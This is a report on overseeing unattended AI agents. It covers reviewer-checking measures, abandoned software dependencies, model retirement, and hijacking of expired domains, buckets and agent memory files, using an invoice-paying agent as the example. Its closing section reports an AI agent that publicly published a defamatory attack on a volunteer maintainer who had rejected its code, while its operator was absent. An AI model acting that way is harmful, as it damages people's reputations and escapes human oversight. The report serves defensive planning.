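If the job is possible, someone other than the operator can use four measures to find out whether it is getting done.

Time spent per item is the easiest measure to collect, because the software often records it already. If the employee approves 20 payments in one minute, nobody has reviewed them. A long time proves much less, since the page may have been open during lunch. In *Habituation at the Gate*, review times rose to several times their earlier level, probably because proposals waited longer in a queue, while line comments declined. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 where they missed it, but the longer figure includes the time spent on the repair. Counting keystrokes would be worse. Those who fixed the defect went without typing for 62% of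 the time, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so software that measures activity could mark careful reviewers as idle.

The rejection rate should be compared with how often the agent is wrong. If one payment in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer of 20 payments a day has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding nothing to reject in a week, so a week without rejections means little. Over a 30-day month the chance falls to about 1 in 400, so after a month without rejections the firm should worry. But if only one payment in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect reviewer will reject nothing in more than half of all months. The firm rarely knows the actual error rate, but it can estimate it by having somebody recheck a random sample of approved payments with plenty of time and the bank's own records. This will also show what the ordinary review missed. A falling rejection rate may just mean that the agent has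 improved, and even a steady rate can mislead if the reviewer has learned to send back something trivial every week.

Reviewers' comments may eventually reveal when reviewing has become a habit. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used data on reviews of agents' code and found that comparing the meaning of reviewers' comments detected a gradual change that standard measures of wording missed. The detector scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which isn't good enough to judge an individual employee.

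Planting errors may help keep an employee alert. It also comes closest to measuring whether the employee would catch a bad payment, as long as no money can actually move. Each error has to resemble the fault the firm fears most, which here is a familiar supplier with a new account number. A doubled amount would be easier to spot, so catching it would be weak evidence that the employee would catch fraud. If catching one planted error puts the employee on guard, a second one the next morning will overstate how carefully they usually check, so the manager should leave a long run of ordinary payments in between. Three planted errors are too few, because someone who catches only half of all bad payments will still catch all three one time in eight. Ten would give a much better estimate, but at one a week they take more than two months, and by then the employee may have learned what the fakes look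 like.

For the fourth measure, the manager asks the reviewer what the agent did last week. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed work and having reviewers reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agent used and where somebody could have stepped in. At the invoice firm, the manager might ask which suppliers changed their bank details and how the agent confirmed the changes. The employee should be free to look things up, because the manager is testing whether and how quickly they can find the answers, not how much they remember. A good answer can still come straight from the agent's own summary, so the manager has to check it against the bank's records.

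The reviewer should also be able to explain how the agent got its result. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test an agent on data about how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the data for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all, and by luck the answer fell within the permitted range. Someone who read only the output could have reported the result correctly without knowing that the method was wrong.

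All four measures become less reliable once people's jobs depend on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Employees who expect this will leave pages open longer and reject the occasional harmless payment to look careful. The firm should tell the employee that it plants errors, and use the results only to decide how far it can rely on the review. If the employee approves a false account change, the firm should treat the agent as unwatched and lower the amount the agent can pay out until the review works again.

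## Planning for software that its maintainers have left

Agents that can run for months are too new for anyone to have counted how many keep running after their operators stop paying attention. Researchers have made similar counts for open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and use. Its maintainers, who fix faults and adapt it to change, are often volunteers. When they lose interest or change jobs, the software stays online and other people's programs keep using it.

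Most of this software comes in packages, bundles of code that each do one job and that programmers can add to their own programs. A package added this way becomes a dependency, meaning software or a service made by others that a system needs to work. The invoice agent might depend on one package to read PDF files, another to connect to the bank and a third to send email, and these usually have dependencies of their own. The firm doesn't pay for any of them and has no contract with the people who wrote them.

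### How often maintainers leave, and who reacts

The most careful count is in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025). The npm registry, which distributes packages for the programming language JavaScript, held more than a million in 2020. The researchers kept those with 10,000 or more downloads in at least one month between 2015 and 2020. They dropped packages that shared a code repository with others or had never been active enough for anyone to notice them stop, which left 28,100.

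A package counted as abandoned if its maintainers had announced it by archiving the code on GitHub, displaying a "no maintenance intended" badge, or writing near the top of the package's description that they no longer supported it. Without an announcement, a package counted as abandoned if it had at least two years of regular work, with ten or more events a year such as code changes and replies to users, followed by two years with no events.

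By these rules, 4,108 packages (15%) lost their maintainers during the six years. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars (similar to "likes") as the others, so choosing popular packages would have given users little protection against abandonment.

The researchers estimated that about 78,000 GitHub projects, or 19 per abandoned package, were directly using one of these packages when its maintainers left and remained active afterwards. In a sample of 2,288 of these projects, only 419 (18%) had removed the package by September 2023, after 13.5 months on average. Projects responded to ordinary updates at about the same rate, 17%, but 44% installed a patch for a known security fault. The 17% and 44% figures exclude projects whose settings installed the new version automatically, which happened with 70% of security patches. There is no comparable automatic response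 to abandonment, because somebody has to choose a replacement.

At any given moment, a project that still used an abandoned package was 1.58 times as likely to remove it if the maintainers had left an explicit notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). For example, if 1% of the remaining projects removed a package each month without a notice, 21% would have removed it after two years. With a notice, the monthly rate would be 1.58% and the two-year total 32%, so most projects would still be using it.

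The study was observational, so the notice may not explain the whole gap. Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between the projects that used the packages, such as their age and how often they changed their dependencies, but not for differences between the packages. Maintainers who leave a notice may also be more likely to recommend a replacement. For packages without a notice, the study measured time from the last code change, when no user could have known that it was the last. Part of the gap must be the time users take to suspect that a package has been abandoned, and a notice removes that delay. Writing one takes a departing maintainer a few minutes, which is a good reason to do the same when retiring an agent.

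### Finished software looks abandoned

Some packages stop changing because they are finished. The npm package isarray only checks whether a value is an array, and it could go unmaintained for years without its users noticing. A finished package and an abandoned one both show an old date for the last change. They differ in whether anyone would respond to a fault, and that difference may not be visible until a fault turns up.

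This is why Miller and colleagues required two years with no activity. When they allowed even three code changes a year, their method flagged too many packages that were finished but still maintained. The strict rule made them confident in the cases they found, but it missed packages whose activity declined gradually.

A looser definition gives much higher numbers. Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, studied 403,048 packages from Maven, a registry for the programming language Java. They called a package abandoned if it had no new version in the two years before September 2024. By that definition, between 21% and 24% of active packages were abandoned each year from 2015 to 2021, and about a quarter of new packages didn't last beyond their first year.

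The npm rate works out to under 3% a year. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of packages, since the Maven study included ones that few people ever used. It also counted only published versions, so a package could qualify as abandoned while its developers were still working on the code. Hasan and colleagues defend the two-year cutoff on the grounds that only 6.6% of packages ever had a longer gap between versions. That is good evidence that a package with no new version in two years won't get another, but it doesn't show that the maintainers have left, because they may have stopped releasing versions once the package was finished.

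Recent activity is weak evidence that a package will stay maintained. Many packages slowed down before they stopped, but 21% of the abandoned ones had averaged more than two new versions a month over their lifetime.

Many organisations check their dependencies by version lag, which compares the installed version of a package with the newest one available. When a package's developers stop publishing, their last release remains the newest, so if that release is installed, the lag stays at zero and the package appears healthy. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, measured how often this might mislead users of Debian, a free operating system assembled from thousands of packages. They scored 11,047 packages on how recently and how often developers had changed the code and how they handled changes proposed by outsiders. The score also gave a small weight to popularity and whether the code was archived.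 Of the 9,918 packages that version lag rated low risk, the new score rated 6,167 (62.2%) high risk. Half of those 6,167 had gone at least 1,067 days without a code change.

Of the 249 packages rated as high risk based on version lag, two thirds were low risk on the new score. They were behind because their developers kept releasing new versions. Panter and Eisty call this resolvable lag, since an update would fix it. They call it terminal lag when no update will ever come.

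Of the 1,129 packages that version lag put at medium or high risk, the new score rated only 18% as high risk, so it rated up-to-date packages as high risk much more often. The 62.2% figure needs some care, because for 27.7% of the packages the researchers had no record of code changes before the evaluation date and assumed a gap of ten years. The score also penalizes finished software. Its activity component shrinks exponentially with time since the last real change, and after a year without one it can be at most 0.13 out of 1. A package like this with no proposed changes and average popularity gets about 19 points out of 100, which falls in the band for "effective abandonment".

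Panter and Eisty also tested the score on packages whose maintainers had formally archived them, after removing archived status from the calculation. The score rated 91% of the archived packages as high risk, but also 55% of the rest. Some of that 55% had surely lost their maintainers without an announcement, but nobody knows how many. The score is useful for listing packages to look into, which version lag is not. Someone still has to find out whether a quiet package has a maintainer, and the obvious way is to ask. In the 18 months the score covered, 44% of the packages received no proposed changes, so their maintainers had no occasion to show whether they were still there.

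### The chance of losing one of 20

A planner can turn the npm figure into a rough forecast. If 15% of packages lose their maintainers over six years at a constant yearly rate, each package has about a 2.7% chance of losing its maintainers in any one year (1 minus the sixth root of 0.85). Suppose the invoice agent depends directly on 20 widely used packages. The chance that all 20 keep their maintainers for a year is 0.973^20, or 58%, so there is a 42% chance that at least one package loses its maintainers. Over three years, that chance rises to 80%.

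The calculation assumes that packages fail independently, but they often don't, because one team may maintain several of them. If five teams each maintained four of the 20 packages, and each team had a 2.7% chance of leaving in a given year, the yearly chance of any loss would be only 13%, but each departure would leave four packages without a maintainer. The constant rate is easier to defend for npm, where abandonments were spread fairly evenly over the six years. A constant rate would be a bad assumption for a brand-new package, because many Maven packages stopped within their first year.

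The biggest problem is that the 15% is an undercount. The researchers needed two years of activity followed by two years of silence to recognise silent abandonment, so in a six-year window they could detect it only in the middle two years, though they could detect announced abandonment in all six. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 4,108 cases were silent. If silent abandonment was equally common in the other four years, the true total would be about 8,200 packages, or 29%. The chance of losing at least one of 20 within a year would then be 68%. The count also leaves out indirect dependencies, of which a program may have hundreds.

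So a planner should treat 42% as a low estimate for 20 well-used packages with separate maintainers. If an agent runs for several years, something it depends on will almost certainly lose its maintainers.

### Which losses are worth preparing for

Losing a maintainer does no immediate harm, because the code still works as it did before. For *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023) interviewed 33 developers who had experienced this. Some had run into concrete trouble. One team couldn't move its product to a new version of Python until it had replaced a core package that had been abandoned. Others had only lost time or were worried about future problems. None reported a security fault from an abandoned package, though several feared one. With only 33 people interviewed, that is weak evidence of safety, and we can learn little from it about the risk that a stranger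 will take over an abandoned package and use it for an attack.

About half of the developers had not prepared for abandonment in at least some cases. Some had too many dependencies to watch, and others preferred to wait until something broke. One developer objected to waiting, arguing that abandonment always makes work for users, who have to start preparing for a breakdown.

The researchers calculate the expected effort of dealing with abandonment by multiplying the probability that it happens and affects the project by the effort required if it does. We can apply this formula to one of the preparations that interviewees regarded most highly, which was to let a program use a package in only one place, so that replacing the package means changing only that place. Suppose that this takes two days for the package that reads PDFs, and shortens a later replacement from ten days to two. At 2.7%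 a year, it saves an average of about 0.2 days a year, so it takes more than nine years to recover the two days. If it instead shortens a replacement from 60 days to ten, it takes about a year and a half. The developers who did nothing were therefore probably right about most of their packages, but they needed to know which were exceptions.

For *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues asked 22 maintainers how they judge whether a package's abandonment matters. The maintainers considered how deeply the package was built into their own code, whether good alternatives existed, how important its job was, and how much it had to keep changing as its surroundings changed. At the invoice firm, the abandonment of a package that formats dates would hardly matter, but a planner would have at least two reasons to worry about the package that connects to the bank: the agent can't pay anyone without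 it, and the bank may change its systems at any time.

The same team built a tool that uses a language model to make this judgment, so that developers would get warnings only about packages that matter to them. People who receive too many irrelevant warnings start ignoring all of them, much as users of coding agents stop reading permission requests. The researchers compared the tool's answers with those of 124 maintainers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. The tool scored 0.68 against the maintainers' first impressions and 0.84 against their answers after they had read its reasoning. The second score is probably too high, since people tend to agree with an argument they have just read. The team expects the true figure to lie between the two.

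Someone still has to receive the warning from a tool like this. One developer in the 2023 interviews worked on a team with a "sustainability engineer", whose duties in each work cycle included finding dependencies that the team could remove. A small firm could instead put a yearly review in the calendar of whoever owns the agent.

### What is different about an agent

A firm can't infer from an agent's long record of successful payments that the agent still has an operator, just as developers can't infer from a package's popularity and past activity that it still has a maintainer. A dashboard with no errors and no overdue updates can mislead in the same way as version lag, because it looks equally good whether someone has dealt with every problem or nobody has looked for one. And if most developers leave an abandoned package in place even after an announcement, a firm shouldn't count on colleagues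 to deal with an agent whose operator has left.

The comparison probably makes agents look safer than they are, though. An abandoned agent goes on making decisions, while an abandoned package just runs the same code as before when a program calls it. A popular package also has thousands of users who might spot a fault and warn each other, whereas only one firm uses the invoice agent. If the employee who set it up leaves without telling anyone, perhaps nobody else will know enough to post a notice.

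The other major difference is that most agents depend on a language model that runs on another company's computers. A developer can keep a copy of an abandoned package and run it indefinitely, but an agent can't use a hosted model after the company retires it. That retirement is close to certain and often has a published date, whereas a package may never lose its maintainers.

### When the model is retired

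In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. Going by the dates in their names, the five models from 2025 that Anthropic had retired by early December 2026 lasted between 12 and 14 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster, but its schedule shows only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

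Google has sometimes moved much faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October. Requests for it now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Companies that resell access to models can set their own terms, and the cloud provider DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
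|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail with a "not found" error |
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | The standard service no longer accepts them |
| Google | Varies: 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 15 weeks for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Some models shut down; requests for others go to a newer model |
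| DigitalOcean | 14 days, but it may follow the developer's dates for models such as Anthropic's | They fail with a "not found" error |

Suppose the invoice firm's employee had built the agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and left in March 2026. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model. Anthropic emails customers who are still using a model it plans to retire, but this email would have gone to the employee's closed mailbox. The agent's hourly runs would have started to fail on 15 June, and the firm would probably have found out from an unpaid supplier. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them of such failures in its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*.

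Retiring the model is unpleasant for the suppliers, but it does end the unsupervised payments. An agent tied to one model can run with nobody maintaining it only until that model is retired, which with the recent Anthropic models would have been a little over a year. Retirement wasn't designed as a safeguard, and a firm shouldn't rely on it as one, because a year of unwatched payments at 4,000 euros a day comes to almost 1.5 million euros.

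Automatic redirection removes even this limit. If the employee had instead built the agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026 and left in September, its requests would have started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash on 8 October, and the payments would have continued. Resellers also redirect requests. Databricks' *Retired models policy* lists Gemini 3.6 Flash itself as retired on its platform from 19 November, with requests redirected to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new model may well be better at the job, but it could also respond differently to an email about changed bank details, and nobody at the firm would have tested it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI advise customers to test a replacement on their own tasks before they switch, which an absent operator can't do. Redirection prevents an interruption for an agent that somebody watches, but if nobody is watching, a clear failure would be safer, as long as it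 doesn't happen halfway through a batch of payments.

Getting the agent working again may take more than changing the model's name in its settings. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that use a non-default value for "temperature", a common setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. In September 2026 Google replaced a ready-made agent that it hosts for developers and gave them 18 days to move. Several of the agent's tools that developers ran on their own computers had new names and input formats. The software around a model can also be shut down. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it had scheduled its Agent Builder, and a service that stored customers' reusable prompts, to close on 30 November 2026. A successor who has never seen the agent's code would have to work through changes like these while the invoices accumulate.

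A firm can prepare for most of this with little effort. It can register the provider account to a mailbox that several people read, and write down which model the agent uses, who hosts it and when it is due to retire. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a short script could check them daily and alert the owner months ahead. Published dates aren't completely reliable. Users in a Google developer forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, reported "not found" errors before the date they had planned for, so the firm should test a replacement model as soon as it gets notice.

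It could also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no provider can retire it. That would protect the agent from an unwanted shutdown, but it would also let an orphaned agent run for as long as those computers do.

If an agent stops because its model was retired, it can no longer start payments, but its bank login and email account keep working until someone at the firm cancels them.

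## Securing the addresses and accounts that get left behind

The invoice agent sends and receives email at the firm's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The firm rents that domain, usually by the year. If the firm closes and nobody renews the domain, it eventually goes back on sale. Whoever buys it can receive everything the bank, the suppliers and the hosting company still send to the old address, including password reset links.

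The same can happen with many other kinds of name. An organisation registers a name, and other people's systems start to rely on it. The organisation then stops paying for the name or deletes whatever it pointed to, but the other systems keep relying on it and will trust whoever registers it next.

How long that trust lasts depends largely on how often the other systems check who holds the name. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) compares three systems that link something of their own to a domain. The Java registry Maven Central lets publishers claim a name by proving once that they control the matching domain. By March 2026, 15% of those claims were based on a domain registration that had since ended. Web certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the right site, expire, mostly after 90 days in this study. About 3% of the certificates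 for newly registered domains had outlasted the registration. ENS, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, offers permanent links and links that it checks on every use. Of the permanent links, 24% were based on registrations that had ended, and no new owner had ever replaced one. The links checked on every use usually stop working within minutes of a change to the domain.

Most of the Maven and ENS registrations that ended did so close to an anniversary of registration, so their owners had probably let them expire. Under 214 Maven names, someone published new software after the domain was re-registered. This may have been an attacker or the original publisher still using an old account. Finding out would require comparing the software's contents and signing keys.

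### 150 abandoned buckets

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in named containers called buckets. After a customer deletes a bucket, another customer can create one with the same name. *8 Million Requests Later*, published in early 2025 by the security company watchTowr, describes what happened when the company created buckets with the names of deleted ones.

Its researchers looked for references to deleted buckets that had probably belonged to governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology and security companies, or major open-source projects. They found about 150 and registered the names by typing each one in and clicking a button. The project cost a little over $400, including searching the logs.

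Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests for files. Computers requested software updates, ready-to-run programs, system images for virtual machines, and templates for setting up cloud servers. Newly started VPN appliances, which let staff connect to a company network from outside, requested their configuration. More than a million requests were for files that tell a build tool which packages to put into a program. The requests came from government networks in the United States, Britain, Australia, South Korea and elsewhere, and from military networks, banks, universities and security companies. Machines that appeared to be the working servers of a major payment card processor requested a program with no signature to prove who had made it.

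Some of the software was clearly still running after everyone had lost interest in it. Houseparty, a social network, closed in 2021, but almost 3,000 internet addresses still sent requests connected with its app. The maintainers of Emscripten, a programming tool, removed one of the buckets from their documentation in March 2015, but computers were still requesting the installer from it more than nine years later. One VPN vendor's own employees tried to set up systems from a template in an abandoned bucket.

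watchTowr sells a service that looks for weaknesses like these, and its write-up ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, so it had a reason to make the results sound alarming. Its logs recorded the internet address behind each request, the file requested and often the type of program asking. They don't reveal how many computers were involved, since one computer can ask thousands of times, or whether a computer would have run the file it received. Some would have refused. An antivirus vendor's old bucket received a huge number of requests from two standard Linux update tools, which check signatures and would have rejected a stranger's files. The researchers also chose organisations with many users, so nobody can work out from this study how often an ordinary deleted bucket is still in use. But the requests for unsigned programs are good evidence that an attacker could have done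 serious damage for very little money.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took over nearly all the buckets and blocked anyone from recreating them. A few went back to vendors watchTowr already knew, because it was hard to be sure who in a large organisation should receive one. In a statement printed in SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms*, AWS said customers had deleted buckets that other applications still referred to, and that the researchers had not notified it beforehand. It advised customers to choose unique bucket names and use a setting, available since 2020, that checks who owns a bucket.

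Losing the name also makes the damage harder to repair. Schneier (2025) points out in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* that a vendor that loses its update bucket can no longer use it to send a fix, and often can't tell who is still running the software.

### Forgotten records and expired email domains

A firm that hosts a website with a cloud provider usually creates a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address book that directs visitors from the firm's name for the site to the provider's name for it. If the firm deletes the site but not the record, this "dangling" record still directs visitors to the provider's name, which another customer may now be able to claim.

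For *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues spent three years monitoring domain names that pointed to cloud services and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. They found 20,904 hijacks, and 31% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one. More than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days. About three quarters of the hijacked pages they collected exploited the good reputation of the victim's domain to manipulate search results, often for gambling sites. They also found fraudulent certificates and stolen cookies, which can let a thief into someone's account.

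The hijacks affected 17,698 names, about 6 in every 1,000 on the final list. A small firm with three or four such names runs a fairly low risk, but a company with hundreds should expect to be hijacked at some point. The researchers found hijacks only of names that customers could choose freely at the provider, so a firm can protect itself by accepting a randomly assigned name where the provider offers one. It should also delete the DNS record before deleting the site, so that the record never points to a name someone else can claim.

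Dead domains can stay in use for a long time. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a case reported in 2022 where someone re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. The domain then served card-stealing code that affected more than 40 online shops. The paper suggests blocking requests to newly registered domains, which would catch a re-registration like this one.

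An expired email domain can be worse, because many services send password resets by email. In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) collected about 93,000 email domains from the public details of 1.63 million npm packages. A bulk search at a domain registrar listed 5,346 of the domains as for sale. The researchers then checked these and confirmed 2,818, though the search may have missed other expired domains. Maintainers with addresses at the confirmed domains had 8,494 packages between them. Any who had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, would have been much safer.

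PyPI, a registry for Python packages, has had at least one known takeover of this kind, in 2022. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes its response. After a domain expires, the owner typically has up to 45 days to renew it at the normal price, then 30 days to recover it for a fee of $70 to $200 or more. Five days later, it becomes available to anyone. PyPI now checks its users' email domains every day. When a domain enters the 30-day stage, PyPI stops trusting email addresses at that domain and won't send password resets to them. In the first few months, it did this to more than 1,800 addresses.

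The same timetable gives the invoice firm up to 75 days to recover its own domain. That is long enough to cover most illnesses, but the registrar's reminders may go to a mailbox at the domain that has just stopped working. PyPI advises users to add a second address at a different domain, which would solve this problem too.

These checks don't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because PyPI assumes both parties agreed to the transfer, as they did in two well-known cases.

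### A gift and a sale

The npm package event-stream, which helps programs handle continuous flows of data, had more than 1.5 million downloads a week in 2018, and over 1,500 other packages depended on it, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages. That summer a stranger offered to take over the work. eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks* quotes Tarr as saying that the stranger "wanted to maintain the module, so I gave it to him". Snyk's *A post mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* says that the stranger received full publishing rights, and that Tarr later confirmed he no longer had any.

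On 9 September, the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, one version of which contained malicious code. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, its security team received the first report on 26 November, 11 weeks later. The code could capture the private keys of people who used Copay, a bitcoin wallet. It worked only inside Copay, which probably helped it go unnoticed elsewhere.

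Tarr did what many people would recommend and found a successor instead of letting the package decay. But he knew almost nothing about the successor and had no way to reverse the handover. If he had kept his own publishing rights for a few months, he could at least have withdrawn the bad version himself.

The website polyfill.io supplied scripts that let old browsers run newer web pages. A contributor quoted in cside's *The Polyfill attack explained* said that the domain had belonged to the web team at the Financial Times and then moved to community management, and that the last maintainer sold it. According to TechTarget, a Chinese company called Funnull bought the domain in February 2024 and also acquired the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who created the service, had never owned the domain and had no say in the sale. He publicly warned websites to stop using the service, according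 to CNCF's *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*.

By June the scripts were redirecting some mobile visitors to scam and betting sites. The security company Sansec estimated that more than 100,000 websites were affected, but cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* puts the number at over 490,000 and says the lower figure was just the maximum that a search tool displayed by default. A week after the service was seen serving malware, the research company Censys found 384,773 sites still linking to it, according to TechRadar's *Polyfill code breach much bigger than previously thought, with nearly 400,000 customers affected*. By then the registrar had suspended the domain, which protected visitors whether or not a site's owner had reacted. The United States imposed sanctions on Funnull in May 2025.

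A developer could have avoided the bad release of event-stream by staying on an older version. Websites that used polyfill.io had no such option unless they kept their own copy of the scripts, because each visitor's browser fetched whatever the domain was serving that day. A planner should therefore worry most about anything an agent fetches afresh on each run. The risk remains. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention a recent case in which someone bought a company that made a widely used WordPress plugin, then published new versions with a backdoor.

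### Devices that no longer get fixes

A router or firewall can become unsafe when its maker stops supporting it, even if its owner never changes. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers equipment at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. A device counts as unsupported when the manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or sends security updates. The agencies warn that attackers working for foreign states use such devices to get into networks and stay there.

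The directive BOD 26-02 requires US civilian federal agencies to deal with unsupported edge devices. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the timetable. Agencies must immediately install any available updates, unless doing so would break an essential function. They have three months to inventory their devices that appear on CISA's list, a year to replace those that were already out of support, and 18 months to remove all the unsupported devices they have identified. Within two years, they need a continuous process for identifying devices nearing the end of support.

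The first removal deadline falls in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge the results, but there is some reason for doubt. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that over 75% of civilian agencies missed a deadline in a separate directive, and that an inspector general found CISA has no power to compel them. If agencies with security staff and a legal duty miss such deadlines, a small firm shouldn't assume that someone will remember to replace an old router. It should record the device's end-of-support date in its inventory and order the replacement before that date.

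### What the invoice agent trusts, and who trusts it

None of these studies covered AI agents, but agents use the same kinds of domains, buckets, packages and routers as other software. They can abandon these resources or rely on ones that others have abandoned.

Suppose one of the firm's suppliers goes out of business and its domain lapses. A year later, an email arrives from the supplier's usual address with an invoice and new bank details. The agent might sensibly reply to the address on file to ask for confirmation, but the reply would go to the domain's new holder, who would confirm. A bookkeeper might remember that the supplier had closed, but the agent's records would show only that it had been quiet for a while. A person at the firm needs to confirm changed bank details through a separate channel, such as a phone number from the original contract, and the payment should wait until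 someone can do so.

Web pages and shared documents carry a similar risk. If the agent reads its payment rules from a web page and the page's domain lapses, whoever registers the domain next can rewrite the rules.

A stranger might also take over the agent's addresses and accounts. The firm's domain matters most, because anyone who controls it can receive the firm's email and reset the passwords of other accounts. The agent holds keys, long strings of characters that let software use an account without a person logging in. Anyone who finds a copy of a key in an old file can use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

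An agent's memory files need the same protection as its keys, though people may not think of them as a security matter. The invoice agent relies on its saved records, so anyone who can edit them can redirect a supplier's payments by changing the account number. A check of only the agent's code and passwords would miss this change.

### Auditing names and credentials

The order of an audit matters, because the firm could lock itself out by closing a mailbox before it has moved the accounts that depend on it. It could do the following once a year, and again whenever an operator leaves:

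1. List every name the firm has registered, including domains, DNS records, buckets and published packages. Bank and card statements will reveal some that nobody remembers, including names that a former employee paid for and claimed back.
2. List every key, password and bank authorisation the agent can use. Next to each one, write down which mailbox or phone can reset it.
3. List what the agent relies on from outside, such as suppliers' domains, packages, download addresses, web pages and the router it connects through. Search its code and its memory files for addresses, and check that each still belongs to the organisation the firm expects.
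4. Secure the names worth keeping. Turn on automatic renewal, pay from an account that doesn't depend on one employee, and register a recovery address at another domain. Make sure that two people can pass the two-factor check.
5. Cancel credentials that nobody needs, starting with those that can move money, then those that can change the agent's memory, then those that can send email.
6. Remove references before deleting what they refer to. Search for anything that still uses a bucket or website, change it, delete the DNS record, and only then delete the bucket or site itself.

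When in doubt, the firm should keep a name. If a domain costs 15 euros a year, keeping it for ten years costs 150 euros, less than the agent's average payment. An old bucket can be emptied and kept for almost nothing. Given Emscripten's nine years of stray requests, it is hard to name a safe date for giving up a bucket that has ever supplied software updates. A domain used only for email is easier to judge, but the firm should wait for at least a full year without a genuine message, since some senders write only once a year.

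Credentials are different because an unused key has no value to the firm. The firm should cancel any key whose purpose nobody can explain, and do so when someone is available to restore access if something important stops.

The audit will miss things. Most of them leave traces, as long as somebody has switched on logging and knows where to look:

| Missed item | Where to look | What it looks like |
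|---|---|---|
| Supplier's domain has a new owner | Public registration record, agent's email | Registration date is later than the supplier's first invoice; a change of bank details follows |
| Agent still uses a deleted bucket or site | Agent's error log | The same "not found" error on every run, which may later stop although nobody fixed it |
| DNS record points to a deleted site | The address itself, search results | An unexpected "under maintenance" page, a new language, or thousands of new pages |
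| Forgotten key | Provider's usage log | Use between scheduled runs, from an unfamiliar address, or after the agent's retirement |
| Someone else can write to the memory files | Storage access log | A change at a time when the agent was dormant |
| Someone is trying to take over an account | Agent's mailbox | Password resets that nobody at the firm requested |
| Router is out of support | Maker's support page, update history | No updates for many months, while the router still reports that it is up to date |

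An agent's errors can stop because a stranger has taken over an address it uses. While a storage bucket's name is unregistered, the agent's requests for a file there fail and the log records errors. If a stranger registers the name and puts a file there, the requests succeed and the errors stop. Somebody glancing at the dashboard would think the problem had gone away, so the firm should find out who fixed an error before closing it.

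## Recognising how an unattended agent goes wrong

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody else has taken over its accounts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular open-source package for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent replied publicly with a link to an article it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

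### The operator who said not to ask

Shambaugh reconstructed the events in a series of posts, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders to look for projects, submit changes and answer comments. The agent also kept a public blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it did report a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

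Shambaugh also analysed the agent's GitHub activity for The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology later in the same stretch, but the attack stayed online. When the agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator says they told it only to act more professionally. They kept it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that their reason remains unclear.

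MJ Rathbun had an operator who answered its messages, so it was never an orphaned agent. For oversight purposes, though, the operator was absent. By the operator's account, nobody read the article before it went out or took it down afterwards. The agent had been reporting comments before it answered them, and the operator told it to stop reporting them.

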